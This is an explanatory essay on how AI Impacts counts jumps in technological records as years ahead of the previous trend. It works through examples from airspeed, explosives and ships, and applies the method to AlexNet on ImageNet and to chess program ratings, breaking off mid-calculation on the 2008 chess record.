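# Measuring jumps in AI records in years of progress at the previous rate

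## What does it mean for a technological record to come years early?

Most technologies improve along a trend. Aeroplanes get somewhat faster each year, for example, and chess programs somewhat stronger. Occasionally a single advance lands well above the trend, and the jump can be measured by how many years the old trend would have taken to reach the same level. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, did this for 38 trends, including building heights, ship sizes and the temperatures at which materials lose their electrical resistance. Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of at least ten years, the smallest the group looked for. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of earlier results, as was every record-setting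 chess program from 1984 to 2018.

The completed cases do not include AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. AI Impacts knew of this gap. Its *Promising research projects*, as quoted in Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, calls Go a "particularly important" case to check, with an allowance for the program's hardware. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noted in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that two AI trends are not very many. A low count of jumps also doesn't mean that the innovations were unimportant. Grace found that innovations with a great reputation often produced no jump. For example, penicillin seems to have helped a lot against syphilis, yet US deaths from the disease never ran ten years ahead of their trend.

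### Counting the years

AI Impacts explains the calculation with made-up numbers. Five years ago, the best value of some quantity was 600 units, and it had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Since only five years have passed, the new value is 95 years early. On the old trend, the quantity would be at 610 units now and would take another 95 years to reach 800.

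The quantity in this example is the *metric*. The values 600 and 800 are *records*, the best anyone had reached by their dates. The 2 units a year are the *previous rate*, the average yearly progress over a chosen stretch of the trend before the new record. A *discontinuity* is a record that came earlier than it would have at the previous rate, and its size is the number of years it was early, in this case 95.

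The count subtracts the years that actually passed, so if the value of 800 had come a century after the value of 600, with nothing in between, the count would be zero. A long standstill followed by a sudden catch-up is abrupt in the ordinary sense, but the new record is exactly on schedule. The count also covers only the jump, not what follows it. The jump was a one-off if the metric goes back to adding 2 units a year after reaching 800, but if it continues at 40 units a year, there has also been a *rate change*, a lasting shift in yearly progress.

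"Years early" can also mean how long a record stood before anyone beat it. Sempere used that reading for the SS Great Eastern, an enormous steamship of 1858. No ship exceeded its length until 1899, so Sempere put the discontinuity at 41 years. AI Impacts instead estimated how long the earlier growth trend of Royal Navy warships would have taken to reach the ship's tonnage and displacement, and arrived at around 400 years. That figure depends only on what happened up to the day of the record. The two studies also used different metrics, which may explain part of the gap between their figures.

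Expressing jumps in years is appealing because it puts different technologies on a common scale. We can't directly compare a 50-degree rise in superconducting temperature with a 100-point rise in chess rating, but we can convert both into years of progress at the previous rate and list them in one table.

### Why AI Impacts started counting

The project grew out of a disagreement about AI. Some observers expect a massive leap in AI capability at some point, and Grace (2015) set out their reasons. Sudden insights seem possible in software, and a company can use a new algorithm without first building a factory. The basic ingredients of intelligence may turn out to be simple, and AI systems that improve software might speed up AI progress.

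Grace thought it worth settling early whether advanced AI will arrive in a jump, because the value of so much other evidence depends on the answer. A forecaster can extrapolate a date for advanced AI from how fast AI is improving and how far it has to go, or from how quickly automation is replacing workers. These indicators are useful if present trends continue until advanced AI arrives, but much less informative if it arrives in a jump. AI Impacts later added that an AI system that appears in a large jump is more likely to come sooner than people predicted, to shift power and to be dangerous. In that case, researchers would do better to study how to prepare for a jump, or get warning of one, than to work out when present trends will reach human level.

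AI Impacts looked to history for a starting estimate of how likely a large discontinuity in AI is. It wanted to know how common large discontinuities are in technology generally, and whether anything about a technology predicts them (for example, whether fields that depend more on ideas than on materials jump more often). Evidence specific to AI could then raise or lower the estimate.

Grace's list of cases began with nuclear weapons, which she put at about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosives, and high-temperature superconductors, at roughly 150 years. In August 2015, AI Impacts offered the public money for more examples. *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) described the offer as an experiment with a new research method, and AI Impacts (2015) published the terms. A good example would earn between $50 and $500, with the highest payments for cases as striking as nuclear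 weapons. An entry needed only a paragraph and some sources, and had to name a cause and a metric in the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B". The group preferred jumps of more than 20 times a normal year's progress, made in less than a year, in a broad category of technology. It had little interest in a particular version of a piece of software.

*Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) described the offer to readers of Discover magazine. It reported that researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley had founded AI Impacts. Elon Musk had funded some of the group's research through grants allocated by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit.

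AI Impacts closed the bounty in November 2016. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* counts about ninety suggestions from the bounty and other sources, including answers to questions on Facebook and Quora and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers took up suggestions for which they could find data and left around fifty unexamined or unfinished. Because the trends were chosen as likely to contain jumps rather than at random, AI Impacts treats the share with a jump as a loose upper bound on how often jumps happen in similar trends.

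Several people worked on the cases between 2015 and 2019, using different methods. In 2019 the group reviewed the cases to make the methods more consistent. Grace reported the main results in April 2020, and AI Impacts (2020) lists her, Richard Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo as the primary authors. The AlexNet case belongs to this last round of work. Grace warned that much of the data was unreliable and expected small errors to remain, but she was confident of the broad outlines.

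### Choosing a metric and a trend

A discontinuity is a jump in a particular metric, so one technology can be discontinuous in some metrics and not in others. AI Impacts gives the example of the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton. A better gin might increase the amount of cotton one worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or change the number of injuries among workers, but these changes need not be equally abrupt. Nuclear weapons gave far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosions cheaper.

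After choosing the metric, the researchers had to decide on the shape of the earlier trend. A *linear trend* adds a constant amount each year, while an *exponential trend* multiplies by a constant factor each year. The choice can greatly change how many years of progress a jump represents. Suppose a metric rises from 100 to 200 over ten years and then jumps to 1,600 in the eleventh. If the earlier trend is treated as linear, at 10 units a year, the jump equals 140 years of progress and the record came 139 years early. If it is treated as exponential, doubling every ten years, the jump equals three doublings, or 30 years of progress, and the record came 29 years early.

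Grace's figure for nuclear weapons assumes an exponential trend. The power of explosives per unit of weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, so each doubling took at least 550 years on average. The first nuclear weapons added more than eleven doublings at once, which equals more than 6,000 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace noted that a linear trend would have given a much more extreme estimate.

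For image recognition, the metric is the error rate in the ImageNet contest, which is the share of images that a program labels wrongly, so a record is a new low. The annual contest began in 2010 and asked research teams to write programs that label images. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate of the first year as 28.2%. The contest was only two years old when AlexNet entered it, and AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* notes that this history is too short to establish the shape of the earlier trend.

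Chess has a much longer series of records, measured in Elo ratings, which rating bodies calculate from game results to measure playing strength. A player with a higher rating is more likely to win, as Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) explains. Only the gap between two ratings is meaningful, and the same gap corresponds to the same expected result whether both players are weak or both are strong. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware. The study assumes a linear trend, so a gain of 100 points counts as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

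### The ten-year and hundred-year thresholds

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years *moderate* and one of at least 100 years *large*. The term *substantial discontinuity* covers both. The made-up record that came 95 years early is therefore a moderate discontinuity.

These limits are conventions. Hsu's article mentions both in September 2015, years before AI Impacts had finished collecting its data, while an ideal entry for that summer's bounty would exceed 20 years' worth of progress. AI Impacts chose ten years as the point at which a jump was big enough to report for its purposes. A nine-year jump is not reported as a substantial discontinuity, though it is hardly a different kind of event from an eleven-year jump.

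The thresholds are not tests of statistical significance either, because the number of years alone doesn't show how often ordinary ups and downs in the data would produce a jump of the same size. In Grace's results, the series for book production in Europe is noisy and has only one data point every fifty or hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the best-guess curve is not very surprising, though it counts as a large discontinuity. But the chess ratings rose so smoothly that she found a record only four years ahead of the trend eye-catching.

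To deal with this, AI Impacts had a researcher judge whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from a well-formed earlier trend, and called those that were *robust discontinuities*. Only 20 of the 88 substantial discontinuities in the collection were judged robust. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) acknowledges that the researchers also had to use judgement earlier, when deciding how to extrapolate each trend.

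## How is the number of years calculated?

The calculation uses the record at the start of the earlier trend, the last record before the jump, and the new record. Deciding where the earlier trend starts and what shape it has is harder than the arithmetic. Depending on these choices, the same record can be only a few decades or thousands of years early.

### From records to a number of years

AI Impacts usually chose its metrics while looking for data, because it couldn't use a metric without historical records. To give a made-up example, if someone suggested that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, the researchers might look for data on the strength of hooks, but also on their cost or how many fish one hook could catch. If they found no ready-made dataset, they searched online until they had most of what was easy to find. They were most careful about the years just before a suspected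 jump. Missing data between two older records of nearly the same size matters much less, because little progress can have happened between them.

The researchers entered the best value they were confident of. If the record in 1909 was between 10 and 12, they entered 10, and if they knew only that progress happened sometime between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015. Dating a new record late makes it look less early. Entering 10 rather than 12 has the opposite effect on the count, because it makes the next record look like a bigger jump, so the researchers might note the higher value where it made a difference.

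The researchers then calculated the previous rate from the first and last points of a stretch that ended at the last record before the new one. For a linear trend, the formulas are:

previous rate = (last record − first record) ÷ years between them

years early = (new record − last record) ÷ previous rate − years between them

For an exponential trend, the formulas are the same but with the logarithm of each record in place of its raw value:

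previous rate = (log of last record − log of first record) ÷ years between them

years early = (log of new record − log of last record) ÷ previous rate − years between them

Logarithms turn multiplication by a constant factor into addition of a constant amount, so an exponential trend becomes a straight line. The base of the logarithm does not affect the result.

AI Impacts calculated the rate from only the two end points of a stretch of records, rather than fitting a line through all of them. The records in between only help the researcher decide whether the stretch is linear or exponential. This makes the result easy to check by hand, but an error in either end point affects the rate more than it would with a fitted line.

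### Two worked examples

The Fairey Delta 2 was a British research aircraft that broke the airspeed record in 1956. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* treats the official records before it as a linear trend. The first was 6.82 miles per hour at 1903.96, which means December 1903, and the last was 822.1 miles per hour at 1955.64. The previous rate was therefore:

(822.1 − 6.82) ÷ (1955.64 − 1903.96) = 815.28 ÷ 51.68 = 15.8 miles per hour per year

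The Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,132 miles per hour, 309.9 more than the previous record. At the previous rate, that gain would have taken 19.6 years. Only about half a year had passed since the previous record, so the new one came about 19 years early.

The jump is much smaller if the trend through the same points is exponential. Airspeed had multiplied by about 120 in 52 years, or grown by nearly 10% a year. The new record was 38% above the last one, so it equals about three and a half years of growth and came only about 3 years early. This was the only jump of at least ten years that AI Impacts found in airspeed between 1903 and 1976, and with an exponential trend it would have found none.

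For nuclear weapons, the metric is relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to produce the same explosion as one unit of weight of the explosive. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats progress as exponential. The trend starts with gunpowder at 0.5 in the year 800 and ends with an explosive called hexanitrobenzene at 1.85 in 1942. The "Fat Man" bomb of 1945 reached about 4,500. With logarithms to base 10, the calculation is:

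previous rate = (log 1.85 − log 0.5) ÷ (1942 − 800) = 0.5682 ÷ 1,142 = 0.0004976 per year

years early = (log 4,500 − log 1.85) ÷ 0.0004976 − 3 = 6,802

Grace's older figure of about 6,000 years came from the same reasoning with rounder numbers.

On a linear trend, the previous rate is 1.35 ÷ 1,142, or about 0.00118 a year. At that rate, the bomb's gain of 4,498.15 equals about 3.8 million years of progress, and subtracting three years barely changes the result. The bomb is a large discontinuity either way, but the two answers differ by a factor of more than 500.

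The explosives data leave out many improvements between 800 and 1942. AI Impacts argues that these don't matter unless they would suggest a different trend, since the rate depends only on the end points. It thinks a different trend is unlikely because the early explosives it knows of all lie close to the existing points, with values of about 1 to 3. Even without the gunpowder point, the bomb is more than 3,000 years ahead of an exponential trend. The data also slightly understate the jump, because the bomb's weight includes all its parts, while the figures for earlier explosives cover only the explosive material.

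### Where the earlier trend starts

AI Impacts did not calculate a number of years for every record. A record needed at least two earlier ones, because a rate can't be calculated from a single point. The researchers also left out records with very ambiguous values and records that probably followed a gap in the data. For example, cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each look more than a thousand years early, but the researchers thought this could easily be because they didn't know about earlier gins.

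For each remaining record, a researcher made a new best guess about the trend so far. Suppose a metric hardly moved from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply. For a record set in 1992, the researcher might measure the previous rate from 1967 rather than 1900, which gives a higher rate and so a smaller jump.

There is often more than one reasonable place to start the previous trend. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it treated them as one linear trend. When it split them into several shorter linear trends, it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

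The same jump can equal very different numbers of years, depending on the trend it is compared with. The Eiffel Tower reached 300 metres in 1889, 130.7 metres more than the Washington Monument of 1884. AI Impacts used this gain in two metrics. For the tallest structure ever built, the trend starts at 5 metres in 10,000 BC, so the previous rate is about 1.4 centimetres a year and the tower came 9,449 years early. For the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time, AI Impacts started a new trend in 1874, when the tallest was a church of 147.3 metres. The previous rate is then 2.2 metres a year, and the tower came 54 years early.

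After one surprising record, the researchers still judged the next one against the old trend. They started a new trend, at the third point, only after two surprising records in a row. This rule prevents a single freak record from raising expectations for later records, but it also means that one burst of progress can produce two discontinuities. For example, according to Grace, five successive Egyptian pyramids raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century. AI Impacts counts each of the first two, the pyramids of Djoser and Meidum, as more than 1,000 years early, and lists none of the later three as a discontinuity.

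The long standstill before the Washington Monument greatly reduced its count. The previous tallest structure, Lincoln Cathedral, reached 160 metres in 1311, and the monument added 9.3 metres. At the long-run rate of 1.4 centimetres a year, this equals 679 years of progress, but 573 years had passed since the cathedral's record, so the monument came only 106 years early. It would have been exactly on schedule if it had added just under 8 metres.

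### Linear, exponential or something else

The researchers treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they generally didn't search for a curve that fitted better. They tended to choose a linear trend if the records did not curve upward, and leaned towards an exponential one in ambiguous cases.

For a metric that rises over time, leaning towards an exponential trend is the cautious choice, because it always gives a smaller count than a linear trend with the same three records. For a metric that falls as technology improves, such as travel time or an error rate, the exponential trend gives the larger count. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* has an example in the time needed to travel around the world. The record fell from 80 days in 1870 to 21 days in 1929, or about one day a year. In 1931 an aircraft cut it to 8 days. At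 the earlier linear rate, saving those 13 days would have taken 13 years instead of two, so the flight came 11 years early. But the flight also cut the record by more than half, which would have taken over 42 years at the earlier percentage rate, so on an exponential trend it came 40.5 years early.

The table shows both counts for this flight and three other records.

| Record | Years early, linear trend | Years early, exponential trend |
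|---|---|---|
| Fairey Delta 2, airspeed | 19 | 3 |
| "Fat Man" bomb, relative effectiveness | 3.8 million | 6,802 |
| SS Great Eastern, tonnage | about 1,790 | 416 |
| Flight around the world in 1931, travel time | 11 | 40.5 |

The steamship Great Eastern is another case where the earlier trend may be neither linear nor exponential. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compared it with Royal Navy warships because there was no long series for ships of all kinds. The size record for all ships can't have been rising much faster than the Navy's, because it was never lower than the Navy's and was only slightly higher in 1855, three years before the Great Eastern, when the liner Persia was the world's largest ship.

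The metric is an old measure of cargo capacity, which shipbuilders calculated from a ship's length and width. By this measure, the size of the largest warship grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, doubling about every 163 years. The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons, almost six times as much as the 1855 warship. On an exponential trend, that increase would take 419 years, but the Great Eastern came only three years after the warship, so it was 416 years early. When AI Impacts used the ship's weight instead, it got 407 years.

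But the growth of warships had been speeding up in a way that neither usual shape captures well. AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fitted the records well. A hyperbola of this kind rises faster and faster and becomes infinite at a fixed date. The formula was:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. The formula implies that 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls in a straight line over the years, and in the Navy's records it roughly does. The line reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage is infinite.

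This hyperbola predicts ships of every size by 1869. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was therefore only 11 years early in tonnage, and the same approach gives 13 years for its weight. The Navy's records contain eleven moderate discontinuities in tonnage and six in weight relative to the usual trends, but none relative to the hyperbola.

Grace points out that the count could hardly have been higher than 11 years so close to the date when the curve becomes infinite. A ship ten times as large would also have come 11 years early, so the low count doesn't mean the ship was unremarkable. The hyperbola is also hard to believe as an account of shipbuilding, because it predicts infinitely large ships in 1869. AI Impacts did not know why ship sizes would follow such a curve, since it understood exponential growth to be much more common in technology. The result also depends on the choice of hyperbola.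 If 1 ÷ tonnage falls in a straight line, rather than 1 ÷ tonnage³, the Great Eastern is again more than 100 years early.

The shape of a trend sometimes becomes clear only later, and then researchers have to decide whether to use what they know now. The essay *description vs simulated prediction*, by a member of the project, separates two questions: how progress actually happened, and how wrong a forecaster at the time would have been. When aircraft first crossed the Atlantic, it wasn't clear whether steamship crossings were improving linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear. With this hindsight, the essay estimates that steamships would have needed 500 years to match the first flight's crossing time. A forecaster who had assumed exponential progress would have been wrong by far fewer years. (AI Impacts' published count for the same flight is 351 years, based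 on speed rather than crossing time. An exponential trend in speed gives about 100.)

For most records, both questions lead to the same calculation. Where they differed, the project mostly described what happened. The essay argues that this makes technologies easier to compare and avoids guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have known. But a high count therefore doesn't show that informed people were surprised. For example, the second telegraph cable across the Atlantic was 1,335 years ahead of the previous trend. The first cable had worked very badly, and the second performed about as well as a typical good cable of its time. The essay suggests that a forecaster between the two would have asked how soon someone would get a normal cable working, which can't be estimated from a line through past message speeds.

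### Which jumps are robust?

The formula gives an exact-looking number even when the earlier trend is little more than a guess. The average speed of Columbus's second Atlantic voyage was 1,465 years ahead of the trend, but that trend is based on only two crossings, one from around the year 1000 and his own first voyage. AI Impacts' rules allow a count from two earlier records, even though two are too few to show what a normal improvement looked like.

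AI Impacts filtered out such cases by judging robustness, and Grace made that judgement herself. A departure from the trend is less surprising if the earlier records are few, noisy or inconsistent, or cover only a short period, so she required a bigger jump when the trend was more ambiguous. She did not set a numerical cutoff.

AI Impacts counted 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 large and 49 moderate. Grace judged 14 of the large ones (about a third) and 6 of the moderate ones (about one in eight) to be robust. We'd expect this difference, since a jump of several hundred years can stand out even from a rough trend, while a jump of fifteen years may be within the ordinary noise.

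The 20 robust discontinuities came from 15 events, because one event can break records in several metrics. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the discontinuities, in structure-height metrics that all had the same values at that time. Grace considers the number of events more informative than the number of discontinuities, since anyone can produce more discontinuities by defining nearly identical metrics.

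A jump of more years is not necessarily more robust. Grace accepted the Eiffel Tower's 54-year jump as robust but not its 9,449-year jump. The larger figure was based on a longer trend with little recent progress, so that trend was a poor guide to what would come next. The 54-year jump was still a borderline case, because the recent trend used to calculate it contained only four points.

AI Impacts calls the judgement subjective, and another researcher could judge differently. For the longest bridge spans, AI Impacts found eight discontinuities and described five as robust to slight changes in how it extrapolated the trend. Grace found only one of the eight, the George Washington Bridge, clearly out of line with what came before. Her test was different and, in this case, much stricter.

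She also assumes the usual trend shape in her judgement. She lists the Great Eastern as a large robust discontinuity, although she notes that its lead falls to 11 or 13 years if the trend is hyperbolic. She counts the Fairey Delta 2 as robust too, although it would be only 3 years ahead of an exponential trend.

Discontinuities in general seem to be more common in trends with unclear shapes. In ten of the trends, the records looked linear at some points and exponential at others, and Grace found a discontinuity in all ten. The 20 trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to contain one. Perhaps some technologies progress more unevenly, which would make their trends hard to classify. But the method could also explain part of the pattern, since a curve that fits badly will sometimes leave the next record far above it. Judging whether each discontinuity is robust should remove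 many of these cases, but not all of them if the judge accepts the same badly fitting curve. Grace expected that further checking might change one or two entries on her list of robust events, and would have been surprised if it changed more than three.

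## How far ahead of the trend was AlexNet on ImageNet?

AlexNet's result was three to six years ahead of the previous trend, depending on how the error rate is expressed. AI Impacts got 3 years for the plain error rate, 4 for its logarithm and 6 for its reciprocal. It included the 6-year figure in a list of notable discontinuities under ten years. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier records to measure a jump, and ImageNet had exactly two.

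The contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each image, and it made an error only if all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) gives winning error rates of 28.2% for 2010 and 25.8% for 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, lowered the error rate to 16.4%. This type of program learns from example images which visual patterns to look for. The next-best team in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's.

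### Three scales for the same error

Measured by plain error rate, the winning result improved by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet improved it by another 9.4 points the next year, which equals 3.9 years of progress at the previous rate. Since only one year had passed, AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts rounds to 3.

AI Impacts doubted that the plain error rate was a good scale for progress, because it expected a program to get from 50% wrong to 49% more easily than from 2% to 1%. If each point becomes harder to remove as the error shrinks, the plain error rate understates later gains.

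On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage cuts in error count as equal progress, so halving the error from 50% to 25% counts the same as halving it from 2% to 1%. The reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of images a program labels per mistake, gives more weight to improvements at low error rates. Going from 50% to 25% raises it from two to four, while going from 2% to 1% raises it from 50 to 100.

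The table applies AI Impacts' formula to the winning errors on all three scales.

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of the error rate | 3.339 | 3.250 | 2.797 | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

These figures match AI Impacts' published counts after rounding. The count rises from one scale to the next because AlexNet's improvement started from a lower error than the 2011 winner's did. A scale that gives more weight to gains at low error therefore makes AlexNet's jump larger relative to the earlier one.

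We can't tell from the records which scale is right, because a straight line passes through any two points, and so the errors of 2010 and 2011 fit a linear trend on every scale. AI Impacts therefore relied on general grounds when it called the logarithm and the reciprocal more plausible.

### A previous rate based on one yearly change

The choice of scale only changes the count from 3 years to 6. The previous rate could matter more, because it depends entirely on the improvement from 2010 to 2011. AI Impacts did not report how a different improvement in that year would change its answer, but this is easy to check with its formula.

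If the 2010 winner had had an error rate of 27.2% instead of 28.2%, and the later results had been the same, the improvement by 2011 would have been 1.4 points. AlexNet would then have come 5.7 years early on the plain error rate, 7.6 on the logarithm and 10.1 on the reciprocal, so a one-point change in the 2010 result would have made it a moderate discontinuity on one of the three scales. With a 2010 error rate of 26.8%, it would have passed ten years on the logarithm too, at 10.9 years. With a 2010 error rate of 30.8%, it would have been only 0.9 to 2.5 years early.

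Russakovsky and colleagues give confidence intervals for the contest results, which show how much a program's error might change with a different sample of test images. To judge how far ahead of the trend AlexNet was, we would also need to know how much the winning error usually falls from one year to the next, and a single yearly change can't show that.

The other entries of 2012 suggest that 2.4 points a year may be too fast. Without AlexNet, the record would have stayed at 25.8%, because no other team beat it. The contest would then have improved by 2.4 points in two years, or 1.2 points a year. At this slower rate, AlexNet's lead over the old record equals 7.8 years of progress on the plain error rate, 10.2 on the logarithm and 13.5 on the reciprocal. (There is no year to subtract, because this version of the trend already runs to 2012.)

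This version departs from AI Impacts' method, which requires the previous rate to end at the last record before the new one. But it is a reasonable estimate of where the contest would have been without AlexNet, and it makes the jump more than ten years on both scales AI Impacts preferred. One weakness is that a single flat year may have been bad luck for the other teams.

AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' rules, but small and reasonable changes to the calculation put it more than ten years ahead. Even then, the discontinuity would be hard to call robust, because the earlier trend has only two points, like the one before Columbus's second voyage.

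### What a ten-year jump would have required

On the plain error rate, no 2012 entry could have counted as a moderate discontinuity, which requires being ten years early. One year had passed since the last record, so an entry needed 11 years' worth of progress, or 26.4 points at 2.4 points a year. Only 25.8 points of error remained, so a program that labelled every image correctly would have been 9.75 years early.

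The other two scales have no such ceiling, because the logarithm and the reciprocal improve without limit as the error approaches zero. By the same formula, a program would have needed an error of about 9.7% on the logarithmic scale, or about 13.3% on the reciprocal scale, to reach ten years of progress. AlexNet missed the 13.3% target by about three percentage points. Its team also entered a version trained on extra images, which missed it by two points with an error of 15.3%.

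The next table shows how many years ahead of the trend various error rates would have been if a program had achieved them in 2012. The human error rate is that of the better human annotator in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range*. The hypothetical year counts are not from AI Impacts.

| Error rate in 2012 | Years early, error rate | Years early, logarithm | Years early, reciprocal |
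|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4% (AlexNet) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 15.3% (AlexNet with extra training images) | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 11.7% (the winner of 2013) | 4.9 | 7.9 | 13.2 |
| 5.1% (the better human annotator) | 7.6 | 17.2 | 46.7 |
| 0% (no mistakes) | 9.75 | no limit | no limit |

On the plain error rate, even a program that went from 25.8% to human-level error in one year would have scored below 8 years, short of the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts' 3-year figure is therefore very weak evidence of whether AlexNet was a big jump. The counts of 4 and 6 years are more informative, because a better program could have passed that threshold on those scales.

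### Did progress speed up after AlexNet?

We need the results of later contests to see whether the rate of progress also changed with AlexNet. Russakovsky and colleagues give the winners' error rates up to 2014, and ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017) gives them up to 2017, when the winning rate had fallen to 2.3%.

| Year | Winning error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error | Images per mistake |
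|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% | 27.8 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 17% | 33.3 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 23% | 43.5 |

The winning error fell by about a third a year on average from 2012 to 2017, compared with 9% from 2010 to 2011. On the logarithmic scale, the later rate is about 4.4 times the earlier one, so the five years after AlexNet brought as much progress as 22 years would have at the earlier rate.

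AlexNet's 36% cut in error is close to the later average. On this scale, it looks more like the first year of a faster trend than a one-off leap followed by a return to the old pace. Later winners kept improving the same kind of program. The 2017 winner, which Hu, Shen and Sun (2018) describe in *Squeeze and Excitation Networks*, was still a convolutional network. Its designers added a component that adjusts how strongly the network responds to each feature it detects, and its error was about 25% lower than the 2016 winner's.

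Measured by the plain error rate, however, AlexNet was a jump between two periods of similar progress. The error rate fell by 2.8 points a year from 2012 to 2017, barely faster than the 2.4-point fall in 2011. But the later gains had to shrink, because only 16.4 points of error were left after 2012, and the yearly fall dropped from 5 points in 2014 to less than one in 2016. The reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of images per mistake, shows the biggest acceleration, from a gain of 0.33 a year before AlexNet to about 7.5 a year after it.

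The evidence for a rate change is still limited because we have only one yearly improvement from before AlexNet. That improvement was a 9% cut, the smallest of the seven in the table in percentage terms. If progress had varied at random around a constant rate on the logarithmic scale, the smallest improvement would still have come first one time in seven. The other 2012 teams failed to beat the old record, which makes a slow early trend more believable because it adds a second year in which the older programs did poorly. Progress probably sped up, but we can't tell from the contest by how much.

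### Other image-recognition records

A longer series of results would help estimate the previous rate. Image recognition is much older than ImageNet. AI Impacts notes that a similar contest, PASCAL VOC, had run since 2005, and mentions LeNet, an image-recognition program that seems to date from 1998, but it used neither to calculate AlexNet's lead. Joining such results to the ImageNet record would be difficult because an error rate of 10% on one set of images may be a much greater achievement than 10% on another with fewer or easier categories. A researcher would need programs tested on both sets, or would have to measure a jump within the older contest alone.

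Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) used a longer image-classification series, with 12 observations, in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, which models long-run progress in AI as the product of computing power and the number of people doing the work. They compared the model with six measures of output, including patents, published papers and chess ratings. It fitted image classification least well, explaining about 66% of the variation, against 93% for patents. The model can't replace AI Impacts' count because it describes the general course of progress rather than how early any single record came. They also point out that scores on image-recognition tests have an upper limit. Programs had already achieved perfect scores on MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits.

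ImageNet also ran a harder contest in which a program had to name the object in an image and show where it was. According to ImageNet, the winning error rate was 43% in 2011, 34% in 2012, 30% in 2013, 25% in 2014 and 9% in 2015. AI Impacts' AlexNet study doesn't cover this metric, but by its formula the 2015 record came 1.7 years early if progress is measured by the plain error rate, 4.7 years early by its logarithm and 11.7 years early by its reciprocal.

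The last of these would be a moderate discontinuity on one of the two scales that AI Impacts considered plausible for image labelling. The trend before it is a little better supported than the one before AlexNet, with three yearly changes instead of one, and the number of images per mistake had risen fairly steadily, from 2.3 to 4.0. But ImageNet's figures are rounded, which makes the count of years uncertain by about two either way, and a different scale would put it well below ten.

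## Did any chess program jump ten years ahead?

No chess program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list was ten years ahead of the trend between 1984 and 2018. The only notable jump AI Impacts found was in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 was about four years ahead, partly because the association had started using faster test machines. The chess result is better supported than the AlexNet result because the list covers more than thirty years.

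### The Swedish rating list

By early 2019 the association, known as SSDF, had recorded 148,673 games by 377 computers, according to *The SSDF Rating List 2019-02-28* (2019). A "computer" here is a program on a particular machine, so the same program can appear several times. The games are slow, with a limit of two hours for the first 40 moves and an hour for the next 20, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020). AI Impacts took the top rating at the end of each year from Wikipedia and did not verify the figures.

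The top rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 3,502 in 2018, or about 55 points a year. A program rated 55 points above another scores about 58% against it on average, counting a draw as half a win. A program released a year after the previous record would have had to beat it by about 600 points, or 11 years of progress, to be ten years early. It would have scored about 97% against the previous leader. The largest gain in any one year was 303 points.

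SSDF tested many programs on the same hardware at any one time, but it moved to faster machines every few years. The four largest yearly gains, in 1985, 1990, 1999 and 2008, all came when the leading program ran on a faster machine than the previous leader had. Mephisto Portorose led in both 1989 and 1990, and gained 111 points after moving to a processor with three times the clock speed.

### The jump of 2008

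The best program at the end of 2007, Rybka 2.3.1, had a rating of 2,935. A year later, Deep Rybka 3 led the list with 3,238. With the trend starting in 1984, the calculation is:

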